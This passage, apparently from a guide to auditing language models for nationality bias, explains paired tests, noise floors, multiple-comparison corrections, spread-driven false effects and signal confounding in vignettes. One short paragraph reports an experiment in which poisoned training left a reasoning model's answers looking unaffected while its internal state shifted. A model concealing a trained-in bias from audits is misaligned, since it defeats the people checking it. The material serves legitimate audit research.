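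Pairing also limits auditors to scenarios that make sense for both countries. A dispute over fishing waters works for Norway and Egypt but not for landlocked Bolivia. As auditors add countries, the shared scenarios are likely to become more generic, and the estimated country effect applies only to scenarios like those.

### McNemar's test for yes-or-no answers

If the model answers yes or no, for example on whether the police acted lawfully, each pair has four possible outcomes. In another invented example, an auditor has 200 scenarios with one run per country:

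| | Country B: yes | Country B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A: yes** | 90 | 22 |
| **Country A: no** | 8 | 80 |

The model answers yes for A in 56% of the scenarios and for B in 49%, so the country effect is 7 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the 30 pairs in which the answers differ. If the country made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour A or B. Writing *b* for the number of pairs with yes only for A, and *c* for the number with yes only for B, the test statistic is

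> (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (22 − 8)² / 30 = 6.5

The test statistic exceeds 3.84, the threshold at the 5% level, so the result is significant, with a p-value of 0.011. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 56% with 49% would give a p-value of 0.16. Similarly, in the Boston and Chicago résumé audit, only the employers who treated the two groups differently provided evidence of a gap.

The formula is inaccurate when few pairs differ, so the auditor should calculate the probability directly, as for a series of coin tosses. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to this exact calculation when fewer than 20 pairs differ. The simplest exact calculation is too cautious, so Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-p" version that counts only half the probability of the observed result. In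 the example, the exact p-value is 0.016 and the mid-p value is 0.011.

McNemar's test also requires independent pairs. If the 200 pairs came from 20 scenarios with 10 runs each, the auditor should calculate the share of yes answers for each scenario and country, then apply the formula for the mean difference to those 20 pairs of shares. Even a sound estimate of 7 points does not necessarily mean that the model favours A, because greater uncertainty about one country can also change how often the model answers yes.

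### The noise floor

Some audits report how often the answer changes when the country changes. In the yes-or-no example, this flip rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. To interpret it, the auditor needs the noise floor, which is how often the answer changes when the same prompt is run again.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the noise floor for a model that made medical decisions about invented patients. They ran each of 16 cases ten times without changing anything. On average, a decision differed between two runs of the same case 8.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. One model's noise floor is therefore a poor estimate of another's, and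 a vague question can raise the noise floor.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also derived the exact relation between the two rates for a yes-or-no answer with one run per version:

> expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + (difference in probability of yes)²

The flip rate is insensitive to modest effects because it depends on the square of the effect. If country A raises the probability of yes by 7 points in every scenario, it adds only 0.07², or about half a percentage point, to the flip rate. The noise floor for the 15% in the example would then be about 14.5%, and the auditor might conclude that the country had no effect. The direction of the flips, 22 against 8, shows that it did. McNemar's test compares these two counts, but it can miss effects that favour A in some scenarios and B in others, because they can cancel out. To detect those effects, the auditor needs to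 run each scenario repeatedly.

Noise can be reduced by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes its choice of words less random. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, this eliminated the disagreement in three of four models running on their own computer, but a model they used over the internet still gave conflicting answers in 22 of 960 comparisons. Miller advises against using temperature zero because it changes the behaviour under study. Suppose a model's probability of answering yes is 60% for A and 55% for B. At temperature zero it would answer yes to both, and the difference would disappear. If the probabilities were 52% and 48%, it would answer yes for A and no for B, which would exaggerate a small difference. Where a developer reveals the probabilities of a one-word answer, Miller recommends analysing those directly.

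Rerunning an identical prompt does not show how much the scores depend on its wording. For a baseline that does, Kumar translated English test items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, then scored the reworded English. Individual scores changed almost as much as they did when the items were translated into another language, though the changes largely cancelled out in the average. A country auditor could similarly reword every scenario and check whether the country effect stays the same.

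If a second model grades free-text answers, the choice of grader adds more uncertainty. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, Messing estimated that ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for the choice of prompt and grader. The auditor has to use several wordings and graders to reduce this uncertainty, because adding scenarios does not reduce it.

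### Many countries, many false alarms

Twenty countries make 190 pairs. If no country effect exists and the auditor tests every pair at the 5% level, about 9 or 10 will look significant by chance. These false alarms tend to cluster, because each country belongs to 19 pairs and one average that is high by chance can affect them all. Reporting only the highest and lowest averages is also misleading, because they would typically be almost 0.4 points apart even if the 20 countries had no real differences and the same noise as in the worked example.

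The Holm correction, which Facchini used, limits the risk of even one false alarm by setting stricter thresholds. The auditor sorts the 190 p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. With 40 scenarios and a standard error of 0.14, the largest country effect would have to be nearly 0.6 points to pass the first step. The mean difference of 0.30 in the worked example has a p-value of 0.04, so it would be far from significant among 190 comparisons.

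Kumar and Vohra and Ravikiran used the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/190, then reports that result and all those with smaller p-values. This method suits an exploratory audit whose findings someone will check again. An auditor who accuses a model of bias against one named country needs the stricter method.

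The auditor can also make fewer comparisons, by naming a few pairs in advance or by comparing each country with the average of all 20. Or the auditor can begin with one overall test of whether the countries differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes such a test for models, repeated-measures analysis of variance, which extends the paired comparison to more than two conditions and could also be applied to countries. An overall test can detect differences that the individual tests miss. For GPT-4.1, Facchini found clear evidence that the nine effects had changed as a set (p = 0.005), although none of the nine changes was individually significant when names were the unit of analysis.

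### Showing that a difference is small

A non-significant result doesn't show that a country effect is absent, since the audit may have been too small to detect it. Miller's formula for planning a test gives the smallest effect that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 2.8 standard errors. For the 40 scenarios, that is 0.40 points. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 points, the auditor would need 71 scenarios.

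An equivalence test can support a finding of no meaningful difference. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) describes a procedure in which the researcher sets a margin based on the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the true effect is below the upper limit of that margin and above the lower one. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% interval is entirely within the margin. Suppose the estimated difference between two other countries is 0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.14. The 90% interval runs from −0.19 to 0.29, so the difference passes the test with a margin of 0.3 but not with a margin of 0.2. An auditor who chose the margin after seeing the interval could get either result.

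Vohra and Ravikiran set their margin for ratings at 0.090 points, the advantage for Black claimants that Lukk had found in decisions about aid. In hiring, they estimated an advantage of 0.047 points, with an equivalence bound of 0.084, just inside the margin. An effect as large as Lukk's is therefore unlikely, but this doesn't show that the effect is negligible, because they took the margin from an earlier result and not from a judgment about how much bias matters. For rankings in lending and medical triage, they couldn't reliably detect effects as small as their margin, so they drew no conclusion about effects of that size.

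A planted disparity, a known difference that the auditor adds on purpose, tests whether the audit can detect a real one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of four sizes in their triage rankings:

| Planted difference (rank positions) | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

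The estimates are close, but the intervals for the two smallest differences include zero. The ranking effect in dispute was 0.067 positions, so these checks do not show that the triage audit could have found it. Kumar raised the probability of the stereotyped sentence by known amounts and repeated the full analysis 200 times for each amount. The analysis detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, 0.04 in 70% and 0.02 in 19%. Most of the real differences between languages were in the range where detection was unreliable. Kumar notes that those that passed the test are probably overestimates, since a small effect is more likely to pass when chance has inflated it.

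The opposite check is to run an audit where no difference exists. Kaplan compared two sets of answers from the same model and, as expected, found no difference. In a country audit, the auditor can run the Norwegian prompts twice and analyse the second batch as if it came from another country.

Adding known numbers to finished answers tests only the statistical analysis. Kaplan changed the models themselves by training them on medical advice, a chosen share of which was subtly harmful. When one model, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, its answers looked unaffected until 90% of the advice was harmful, although readings of its internal state shifted steadily as that share rose. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily too. An audit could therefore recover every number planted in its data and still miss a bias that the model's settings keep out of its answers. An easier check than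 retraining is to add an instruction to rate one country's police a point lower and see whether the whole procedure, from prompt to estimate, recovers the one-point difference.

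## Why yes-or-no decisions can show a false country effect

An auditor can measure a gap in yes-or-no answers precisely and still misinterpret it. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this objection to audits of employers in 1993. Suppose employers think two groups are equally good on average, both in what applications show and in what they leave out, but are less certain about members of one group. A yes-or-no decision can turn that difference in certainty into a difference in acceptance rates. Heckman (1998) concluded in *Detecting Discrimination* that audits can indicate discrimination where there is none and can hide it where it exists.

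### One threshold, two spreads

Suppose a judge is evaluating job applicants from countries A and B who have identical résumés. The judge adds a guess about each applicant's unseen quality to the quality shown on the résumé, and says yes if the total reaches a fixed bar. The guesses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 for both countries, but a standard deviation (spread) of 1 for A and 2 for B.

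Let *t* be the unseen quality an applicant needs to reach the bar. It is high for a weak résumé, and negative for a résumé strong enough to clear the bar on its own. Then

> probability of yes = 1 − Φ(*t* / spread)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. At a threshold of 1, this gives 1 − Φ(1) = 15.9% for A and 1 − Φ(0.5) = 30.9% for B.

| Threshold *t* | Country A (spread 1) | Country B (spread 2) | Apparent favourite |
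|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | B |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | B |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | Neither |
| −1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | A |
| −2 | 97.7% | 84.1% | A |

The judge guesses both very high and very low values for an applicant's unseen qualities more often for B. A weak résumé succeeds only if the guess is unusually high, and a strong one fails only if it is unusually low, so B gets more acceptances among weak résumés and more rejections among strong ones. The judge therefore appears to favour B when résumés are weak and the other group when they are strong, although it values neither group more. The country does change the answers, but this is not evidence of a preference.

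The size of the gap depends on how the judge uses the uncertainty. Employers who read the same résumé have the same information, so it is not obvious why 15.9% of them would say yes rather than all or none. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, suggests that employers may make different random guesses about what they can't see, or that unseen qualities may matter more at some firms than at others. If every employer compared only the average expectation with the bar, the spread would make no difference. But if every employer said yes whenever the chance of reaching the bar was at least 25%, then with the bar at 1, all the applicants from B would pass and all those from A would fail.

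Heckman applied the objection to audits that sent Black and white testers to apply for jobs in person. In Washington, only the white tester got the job in 19.1% of 241 audits, and only the Black tester in 5.8%. In Denver, the figures were 4.8% and 8.3% of 145 audits. He argued that such differences might reflect only how well qualified the researchers had made the testers look, which studies rarely reported. He couldn't show that this had happened, because nobody knew which group had the wider spread or whether the testers were strong or weak compared with ordinary applicants.

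### Neumark's correction

Neumark found a way to separate a difference in spread from a penalty, provided that the applications vary in quality. A qualification that matters to the judge affects the outcome less for a group with a wider spread, because unseen quality accounts for more of the result. Comparing how strongly each group's acceptance rate responds to the same qualification therefore gives the ratio of their spreads.

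Suppose the judge in the example also takes half a point off every applicant from B. The auditor tests a weak résumé, with a threshold of 1, and a medium one, with a threshold of 0:

| Résumé | A: yes | B: yes | A: *z*-score | B: *z*-score | B: *z*-score × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15.9% | 22.7% | −1.00 | −0.75 | −1.50 |
| Medium | 50.0% | 40.1% | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The *z*-score for each acceptance rate is the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution falls. The better résumé raises it by 1.00 for A and 0.50 for B, so B's spread is twice as wide. Doubling B's *z*-scores puts both groups on the same scale, where B is half a point lower for both résumés, which is exactly the penalty. An auditor who used only the weak résumé would have concluded that the judge favoured B.

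Neumark estimates the penalty and the ratio of spreads together from real data, using a statistical model called a heteroskedastic probit. The model assumes that judges apply a threshold, that unseen quality follows a normal distribution, and that at least one qualification affects the decision and counts equally for both groups. The last assumption is the hardest to defend in a country audit, because a certificate in English, for example, may reassure an employer more about an applicant from Brazil than about one from Ireland. If the applications vary in several qualifications, the auditor can check whether all of them imply the same ratio of spreads, which would support the assumption but not prove it.

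Neumark applied the method to the résumé audit in Boston and Chicago, where better credentials had helped applicants with Black-sounding names less than those with White-sounding names. He estimated that the spread was 15 to 37% wider among applicants with Black-sounding names, though the difference was not statistically significant. The correction raised the estimated penalty from 3 percentage points to between 5 and 9, but it also raised the standard error from less than 1 point to about 4.

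### What happened to earlier findings

Researchers cannot apply this correction to most field experiments because the applicants are all about equally qualified. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, counted more than 80 experiments since 2000 but found only ten with suitable data. The six labour-market studies provided 13 estimates, all of which showed discrimination before correction, but only six of those estimates still did afterwards.

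These are the results for applicants of foreign origin, with callback gaps in percentage points:

| Applicants | Gap before correction | Gap after correction (standard error) | Spread relative to majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish, in Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Middle Eastern, in Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Chinese, in Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| Indian, in Canada | −5.6 | −10.1 (4.1) | 1.26 |
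| Pakistani, in Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Greek, in Canada | −3.5 | −16.9 (20.8) | 1.54 |
| British, in Canada | −3.1 | +3.1 (4.5) | 0.75 |

(The Canadian figures come from the résumés Oreopoulos sent, but they combine résumés with domestic and foreign degrees and experience, so they differ from the rates he reported for each type.)

The correction hardly changed the estimate for Pakistani applicants and made the one for Greek applicants much larger. Both estimates lost significance because the more flexible model is far less precise, as Neumark and Rich acknowledge. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that seven of the 13 findings were false. The Turkish and British results are better candidates for a false effect because their signs changed.

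A result from a Malaysian study suggests that the correction can fail. It turned a 15-point gap against Malay graduates, compared with Chinese graduates, into a 24-point gap in favour of the Malay graduates. For the corrected gap to be right, employers would have to be about nine times as uncertain about the Chinese graduates, which is hard to believe. Yet the data easily passed the check that all qualifications imply the same ratio.

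All seven estimates from the four housing studies remained significant after correction. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords care about little besides the ability to pay, which an enquiry can show, whereas employers care about many things that a résumé leaves out. If so, vignettes that leave out less of the relevant information should be less vulnerable to the objection.

### Could a language model behave this way?

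In a language model audit, the unseen quality is whatever the vignette omits, such as an applicant's actual skill or the police's reason for detaining a journalist. A model's predictions about it may be less certain for countries that appear less in the training data, which would act like a wider spread in that quality. This is an inference, because the evidence concerns models' factual knowledge, not the uncertainty of their judgments.

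Models are much more accurate about some countries than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% about Ethiopia. *NaijaFacts* (2026) found that models answering in English were about 30 percentage points less accurate on Nigeria than on the United States and the United Kingdom. The United States is far more prominent online than the United Kingdom, but accuracy on the two differed by at most one percentage point in any language, so the amount of text about a country is an imperfect guide to how accurate a model is about it.

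Poor knowledge of a country could also narrow the spread, by leaving the model with a stereotype. The research survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence that models portray socially subordinate groups as more uniform than dominant ones. So an auditor can't assume that the less familiar country has the wider spread.

A model's uncertainty also may not follow a normal curve. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to rate the reliability of another participant's report from 0 to 1. Many answers were exactly 0.5, which makes the report worthless, while almost none fell between 0.5 and 0.6. The most common explanation was that the participant had no track record. GPT-5.6-luna at high reasoning effort gave this answer for 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those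 described as white, but Claude Opus 5 never gave it. If a model switches to a default answer like this, Neumark's correction would fit a normal curve to uncertainty that isn't normally distributed.

The objection could matter for Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no hiring audit, which did not correct for spread. The favoured group in that audit reversed between GPT-3.5 and most newer models. If the models were less certain about one group, a change in strictness could have caused this reversal without any change in how they valued the groups. The study doesn't show that this happened, but its profiles varied in grades, degrees and work history, so the data might allow a test.

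### Ratings, probabilities and graded cases

Employers rarely provide ratings, but an auditor can ask a model for one instead of a decision. If the rating reflects the expected quality of the case, a wider spread makes individual ratings more variable but doesn't change their average, so the auditor can estimate the mean difference across scenarios as usual. Neumark notes that studies of prices, such as quotes for car repairs, are easier for the same reason.

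Even with ratings, the ends of the scale can create a false country effect. Suppose a model's ratings would centre on 6 for both countries, with spreads of 1 and 2, but the scale stops at 7. Recording higher values as 7 lowers the averages to about 5.9 and 5.6, a false difference of 0.3 points. If a model uses only a small part of the scale, a real effect can instead look smaller. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) could not rule this out for Gemini, whose ratings covered a narrow range.

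Averages can also hide different treatment. In the experiment by Arnold and colleagues, GPT-5.6-luna dismissed a Black male professor's reports 27% of the time and a white male professor's reports 10% of the time. Both received an average reliability rating of 0.77, because the model rated the Black professor as more reliable when it did assess him. Auditors should therefore compare the full distributions of ratings as well as the averages.

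Analysing the model's answer probabilities reduces noise but does not remove the objection, since the probabilities in the first example would still be 15.9% and 30.9%. It also helps little if the cases are too clear-cut. In *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), many requests produced a near-certain yes or no whatever the person's background, so the paper also analysed the less extreme requests separately.

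The best way to avoid a false country effect in yes-or-no answers is to vary the strength of each scenario. In the border-police vignette, the auditor could vary the length of the detention from one hour to several days, ask whether it was justified, and plot the share of yes answers against length for each country. If the model is only less certain about one country, that country's curve will be flatter, but both curves will cross 50% at the same length. If the model is more lenient towards one country, that country's curve will cross 50% at a longer detention. Comparing the crossing points requires the noise in the model's judgments to be symmetric around the same centre for both countries, but not normally distributed.

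This comparison still assumes that an extra hour means the same thing in both countries, which may not be true if one country's law allows detention for 24 hours and the other's for 72. The auditor could state the legal limit in the vignette. None of these methods removes differences in the model's average beliefs about countries, which shift the ratings and the crossing points just as a preference would.

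### Is unequal treatment from uncertainty discrimination?

Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, in which an employer dislikes a group, from statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses beliefs about a group to judge its members. The latter term usually refers to judgments based on beliefs about averages, such as an assumption that immigrants speak worse English. According to Neumark and Rich, American law prohibits both kinds, and European Union law appears to as well. Heckman and Siegelman's objection concerns beliefs about how much a group's members vary. Neumark calls discrimination based on such beliefs "second-moment" statistical discrimination.

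Neumark argues against counting the effects of assumptions about spread as discrimination. As far as he knows, legal scholars have not treated such assumptions as discriminatory. He also regards the resulting gap as an artefact of sending applicants who are all about equally strong. Real applicants vary in strength, so employers would select fewer strong applicants and more weak ones from the group they are less certain about. The overall gap would then depend much less on the researcher's choice of résumé.

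It can also be argued that the gap is discrimination because it harms individual applicants. At a threshold of −1, a strong applicant from country B has a 69% chance of acceptance, while an identical applicant from A has an 84% chance. Weaker candidates from B do unusually well, but that doesn't help the strong applicant who is rejected. American rules on sex discrimination in employment require employers to judge people by their own capacities, and uncertainty about a whole nationality is not a fact about any one applicant's capacities. The gains and losses also may not balance, for example if a screening system sees mostly strong applications. Employers who dislike risk might also penalise the less certain group at every level. Neumark and Rich accept that this could count as discrimination, but doubt that it explains their results, because the minority had the wider spread in only about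 half of their estimates.

For judgments about people, the second answer is more convincing. An auditor who requires invariance should count the gap as unequal treatment, but should not call it a preference for one nationality without evidence from ratings or graded cases. A state has no comparable claim to be judged apart from its record. If its police behave less predictably, greater uncertainty about an unexplained detention is accurate. If the model is uncertain only because it has little information about the country, the gap is an error under the accuracy standard.

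## What else changes when the country name changes

Graded cases and ratings can rule out a difference in certainty, but any country effect that remains may still not be due to nationality. Someone who reads "Egypt" instead of "Norway" will picture a different border, different laws and a different risk to the journalist. This problem is signal confounding. The country name changes the model's assumptions about other features of the scenario, so the auditor cannot attribute the effect to nationality alone.

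The two vignettes in a pair need information equivalence, meaning that both lead the reader to the same beliefs about everything except the feature under study. Random assignment does not guarantee this, because it balances the people who read each version but not what they imagine when they read it. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, reviewed experiments of this kind in political science and found signs in only 14% that the researchers were aware of the problem.

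### What readers infer from "democracy"

Democracies almost never go to war with each other. One possible reason is that their voters are reluctant to attack a fellow democracy. The political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested this in 2013 with a vignette in which a country will have its first nuclear bomb within six months and has refused all requests to stop. Some respondents read that the country is a democracy and others that it is not, and all say whether they would support using force against it.

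Dafoe and colleagues gave a version of this vignette to 3,080 Americans in July 2015 and added placebo questions, which cover features the experiment is supposed to leave unchanged. Respondents guessed the country's region, wealth, religion, racial make-up, oil reserves and military spending, and its trade, investment and military ties with the United States. The questions were about the country as it was ten years earlier, so that respondents would not treat these features as results of its form of government.

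When the vignette gave no other details, the two groups differed on all of these points. Readers of the "democracy" version imagined a richer country, more likely to be white, Christian and allied with the United States. Dafoe and colleagues explain the pattern with a "realistic Bayesian" model, in which readers know roughly which features go together in the real world and adjust their guesses to match. A researcher can therefore predict the problem, because whatever differs between real democracies and dictatorships will probably differ in readers' minds too.

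Telling respondents that the situation was general, and not about a specific country in the news, made little difference. *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* reports that around 20% of respondents in Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine still thought of specific countries after being told this.

### Stating details or leaving the matter to chance

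Dafoe and colleagues tried two better remedies. One was a version of the vignette that stated the country's military strength, trade and alliances. The groups' beliefs about trade and alliances, and about the related matters of investment and joint exercises, moved closer together, but a difference nearly always remained. Beliefs about region, wealth, religion, race and oil, which the text did not mention, still differed widely.

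The other version embedded a natural experiment, a story in which chance decides the feature under study. Country A was a fragile democracy when an army officer shot its president. In one telling, the bullet hits his head, he dies and the military takes power. In the other, it hits his shoulder, he survives and the country remains a democracy. Where the bullet hits has nothing to do with the country's religion or oil, so readers have no reason to revise their beliefs about them. The two groups' beliefs about the country were closest in this version, even on trade and alliances, which another version had stated outright.

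An embedded natural experiment has its own weaknesses. A president who survives a shooting may win sympathy for reasons unrelated to democracy, so Dafoe and colleagues also wrote a version in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy. The effect of the shooting reversed, as it should if it came from the form of government. In another study, a lottery decided whether an employee got a free childcare place, but readers' beliefs about the employer still differed somewhat depending on the result. The researchers suspect that readers given the losing outcome inferred that the firm had offered very few places.

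Respondents were less willing to attack a democracy in every version of the nuclear vignette, and the estimated effect was slightly larger in the assassination story. A failed placebo test therefore shows only that other beliefs could explain an effect.

### Does "democracy" signal race?

Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024), in *Separate but Unequal*, argued that one of those other beliefs explains most of the result: Americans who read "democracy" assume that the population is white, and this makes them less willing to attack. They surveyed 1,626 Americans with the nuclear vignette. A third read nothing about race, and the rest read that the population was predominantly white or predominantly non-white.

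| What the vignette stated about race | Effect of "democracy" on support for strikes (five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.31 |
| Predominantly white | −0.31 |
| Predominantly non-white | −0.19 (not significant) |

Rathbun and colleagues expected this pattern because, if readers already assume a democracy is white, only calling it non-white would change what they believe. The reduction was not significant in the whole sample, but describing the country as non-white removed the effect entirely among respondents who scored above the median for ethnocentrism, a belief in the superiority of one's own culture. In a second survey of 2,659 people, this information cut the effect by 45%.

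Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the data and rejected the claim. Their best argument is that the effect of democracy did not shrink when both the democracy and the dictatorship were described as white. If readers assume that dictatorships are non-white, it should have shrunk, because the description removes the racial difference between the two countries. They also found that respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a non-white country than a white one (p = 0.15), and that the reduction in the second survey fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

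They also questioned the placebo evidence. In the 2015 survey, 16% of those who read about a democracy thought the country was likely to have a white majority, compared with 6% of those who read about a non-democracy. But the question may have made people think about race. Some respondents had first described the country in their own words, and none mentioned skin color.

The gap between 16% and 6% also seems too small to do the work. For a ten-point shift in belief to produce an effect of 0.31, the belief itself would have to change support by about 3 points on a scale that runs from 1 to 5. (This is a rough calculation, since it applies guesses from one survey to another.)

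The reply is convincing against the claim that race explains most of the effect, because democracy still lowered support by 0.25 points (p = 0.02) when race was stated. It does not rule out some contribution from race. The difference between 0.31 and 0.25 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.4, so the first survey provides little information about how much of the effect race might account for.

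An auditor who suspects signal confounding can follow the same steps. The signal has to change a belief, the belief has to change the answer, and fixing the belief has to shrink the country effect. Even then, Tomz and Weeks point out, the effect could have shrunk either because the signal changed the answer through the belief or because the signal matters less when the belief is true.

### What a model may assume about the detained journalist

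A model can use the country's name to fill in much of what the border-police vignette leaves out, but only some of these assumptions justify a different rating.

| What the model may assume | When it justifies a different rating |
|---|---|
| Police in this country often detain reporters for their work | When the question asks about the likely reason for the detention |
| The law allows 48 hours, or a judge must approve the detention | When the question asks whether the detention was lawful and the text leaves out the law |
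| This is a particular case that was in the news | Almost never, because that case has facts of its own |
| The country is at war or in a dispute over the border | When the dispute affects this border at the time of the story |
| The country is poor, Muslim or allied with Russia | Not on its own |

A relevant assumption can still be false or exaggerated. Egypt's record on press freedom may justify some suspicion of its police, but not certainty that they detained this reporter for her work. A subtler problem is that the model may recognise a real case in the vignette. If it has read that a country's police beat a reporter in custody, it may condemn a beating that the vignette never mentions.

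When the journalist's nationality varies and the police are always Peruvian, the model may assume that an Eritrean lacks the right visa and a Norwegian has it. A missing visa would be a reason to hold someone at a border. Stating in the vignette that her papers are in order removes that reason.

### Controlling what the model assumes

Stating the missing details, such as the legal limit on detention, controls only some of the assumptions that can vary with the country name, and adding too many details soon produces an unbelievable country. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials. The same sentence can also mean different things in different countries. Given "An independent judge approved the detention," a model may treat the judge as independent if the country is Norway but not if it is Eritrea.

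Added detail can also shrink the effect of the country name without removing any assumption. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) repeated three well-known survey experiments with more and less context. Effects were smaller with richer context, apparently because respondents were less able to recall the feature that varied. A study described on the blog Political Violence at a Glance also found stronger effects in short vignettes, but the researchers suspect that readers of the short versions inferred race and religion from the form of government. To check whether a detail removed an assumption or only distracted from the country name, an auditor can run another version with irrelevant detail of the same length, such as the contents of the journalist's luggage. If the country effect falls from 1.0 to 0.9 with the luggage and to 0.4 with the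 legal limit, most of the second drop comes from the information about the law rather than the added length.

No bullet turns Norway into Egypt, so an embedded natural experiment is hard to write for countries. Dafoe and colleagues could not think of a plausible one with Belgium as the democracy and Egypt as the non-democracy. Chance can still decide which country's officers are on duty:

> Police from several countries guard a border crossing. A draw decides which country's officers work each week. This week they are from [COUNTRY]. They hold a foreign journalist for 48 hours without giving a reason.

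The border, the local law and the journalist no longer change with the officers' country, but the officers' training and habits still do. The vignette is also now about an international mission, so the auditor may learn little from it about how the model judges police working in their own country.

Placebo questions also work on models. In fresh sessions, the auditor shows the model each version and asks how likely it is that the law allowed the detention, that a court could review it, or that the country was at war. Gaebler and colleagues checked that models could recognise an applicant's race and gender. These questions go further by testing what else the model infers from the country name. A direct question can create an assumption that the model would not otherwise have made, as the dispute over race shows, so it is safer to ask for an open description of the situation before asking specific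 questions. Even then, an assumption that the model reports in one session may not be what produced its rating in another.

### Comparing similar countries, real and invented

An auditor can keep the same vignette and choose the countries more carefully. Norway and Denmark have similar incomes, courts and press laws, so those factors would not easily explain a large gap between their ratings. But this approach excludes the comparisons that raise the most concern, such as Norway with Eritrea, because those countries cannot be matched on income and regime. Countries that do match on both may still differ in other ways, and the model may not have learned that they are alike.

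With many countries, the auditor can instead regress the ratings on country attributes. Suppose that in an audit of 30 countries, ratings rise by 0.02 points for every point on a press-freedom index that runs from 0 to 100. Ratings for two countries 70 points apart on the index should then differ by 1.4. If they actually differ by 2.0, press freedom does not account for the other 0.6, which might come from prejudice, from the countries' courts or from a famous case. The regression also doesn't show that the 1.4 is justified, because a model that exaggerated the faults of every unfree country would produce a steeper line. Income, regime and press freedom also tend to be correlated, and 30 countries give only 30 observations, however many vignettes the auditor runs, which is too few to separate several attributes with much confidence.

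Invented countries have no past incidents or current disputes. Brutger and colleagues cite experiments set in "Gorendy" and in a conflict between "Malaguay" and "Westria". An auditor could describe Gorendy with Eritrea's income, courts and press laws, then compare its rating with Eritrea's. If Eritrea scores lower, the difference comes from something other than those attributes, such as Eritrea's reputation or an attribute the description left out.

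Invented names can still suggest a real region. "Malaguay" sounds South American and "Westria" sounds European, so the auditor needs several names for each description and should ask the model which region each name suggests. A detailed description may also lead the model to identify the real country it is based on.

Brutger and colleagues found little evidence that results depend on whether the actors are real, invented or unnamed, although effects were stronger when well-known real figures endorsed a policy. This supports using invented countries to test something else, such as whether voters punish a leader who backs down. It is much less reassuring for a country audit, which tests the effect of the country's identity. An audit that used only invented countries would show how a model responds to poverty or censorship but would miss anything the model associates with a particular country,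 such as Eritrea.

### Personal names add class and migration

A personal name is less conspicuous than an explicit nationality but conveys more. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an experiment on American attitudes to welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. When the text included a rating of the applicant's quality as a worker, readers' beliefs about her work experience and criminal convictions differed less between names. But their beliefs still depended on the name when it came to whether she grew up in a poor family and whether she would soon have another child.

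Names that signal a country have the same problem. Parents of different classes, religions and generations choose different names, so an audit could find different country effects depending on whether it took its Egyptian names from a football team or a university's staff. A foreign name also leaves a person's migration history unclear. On a résumé in Toronto, "Nguyen" could belong to a recent arrival from Vietnam or to someone whose grandparents came to Canada, while "Vietnamese citizen" suggests a person who may need a work permit. In Oreopoulos's experiment, résumés with a Greek name received fewer callbacks, probably because of the applicant's apparent ancestry rather than nationality.

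An auditor who wants to study nationality should specify each person's citizenship, place of birth and right to work, and choose names from different social backgrounds. The auditor could identify which names to drop by asking the model to guess each person's country and parents' education from the name alone.

### The language of the prompt is a separate signal

Asking about Norway in Norwegian and about Vietnam in Vietnamese changes the language as well as the country, and the same question about the same state can get a different answer in another language. In *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to political questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75% of the time,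 but chose it about half the time on questions that were not about China.

The researchers attribute the difference to the training data. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, and found that 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

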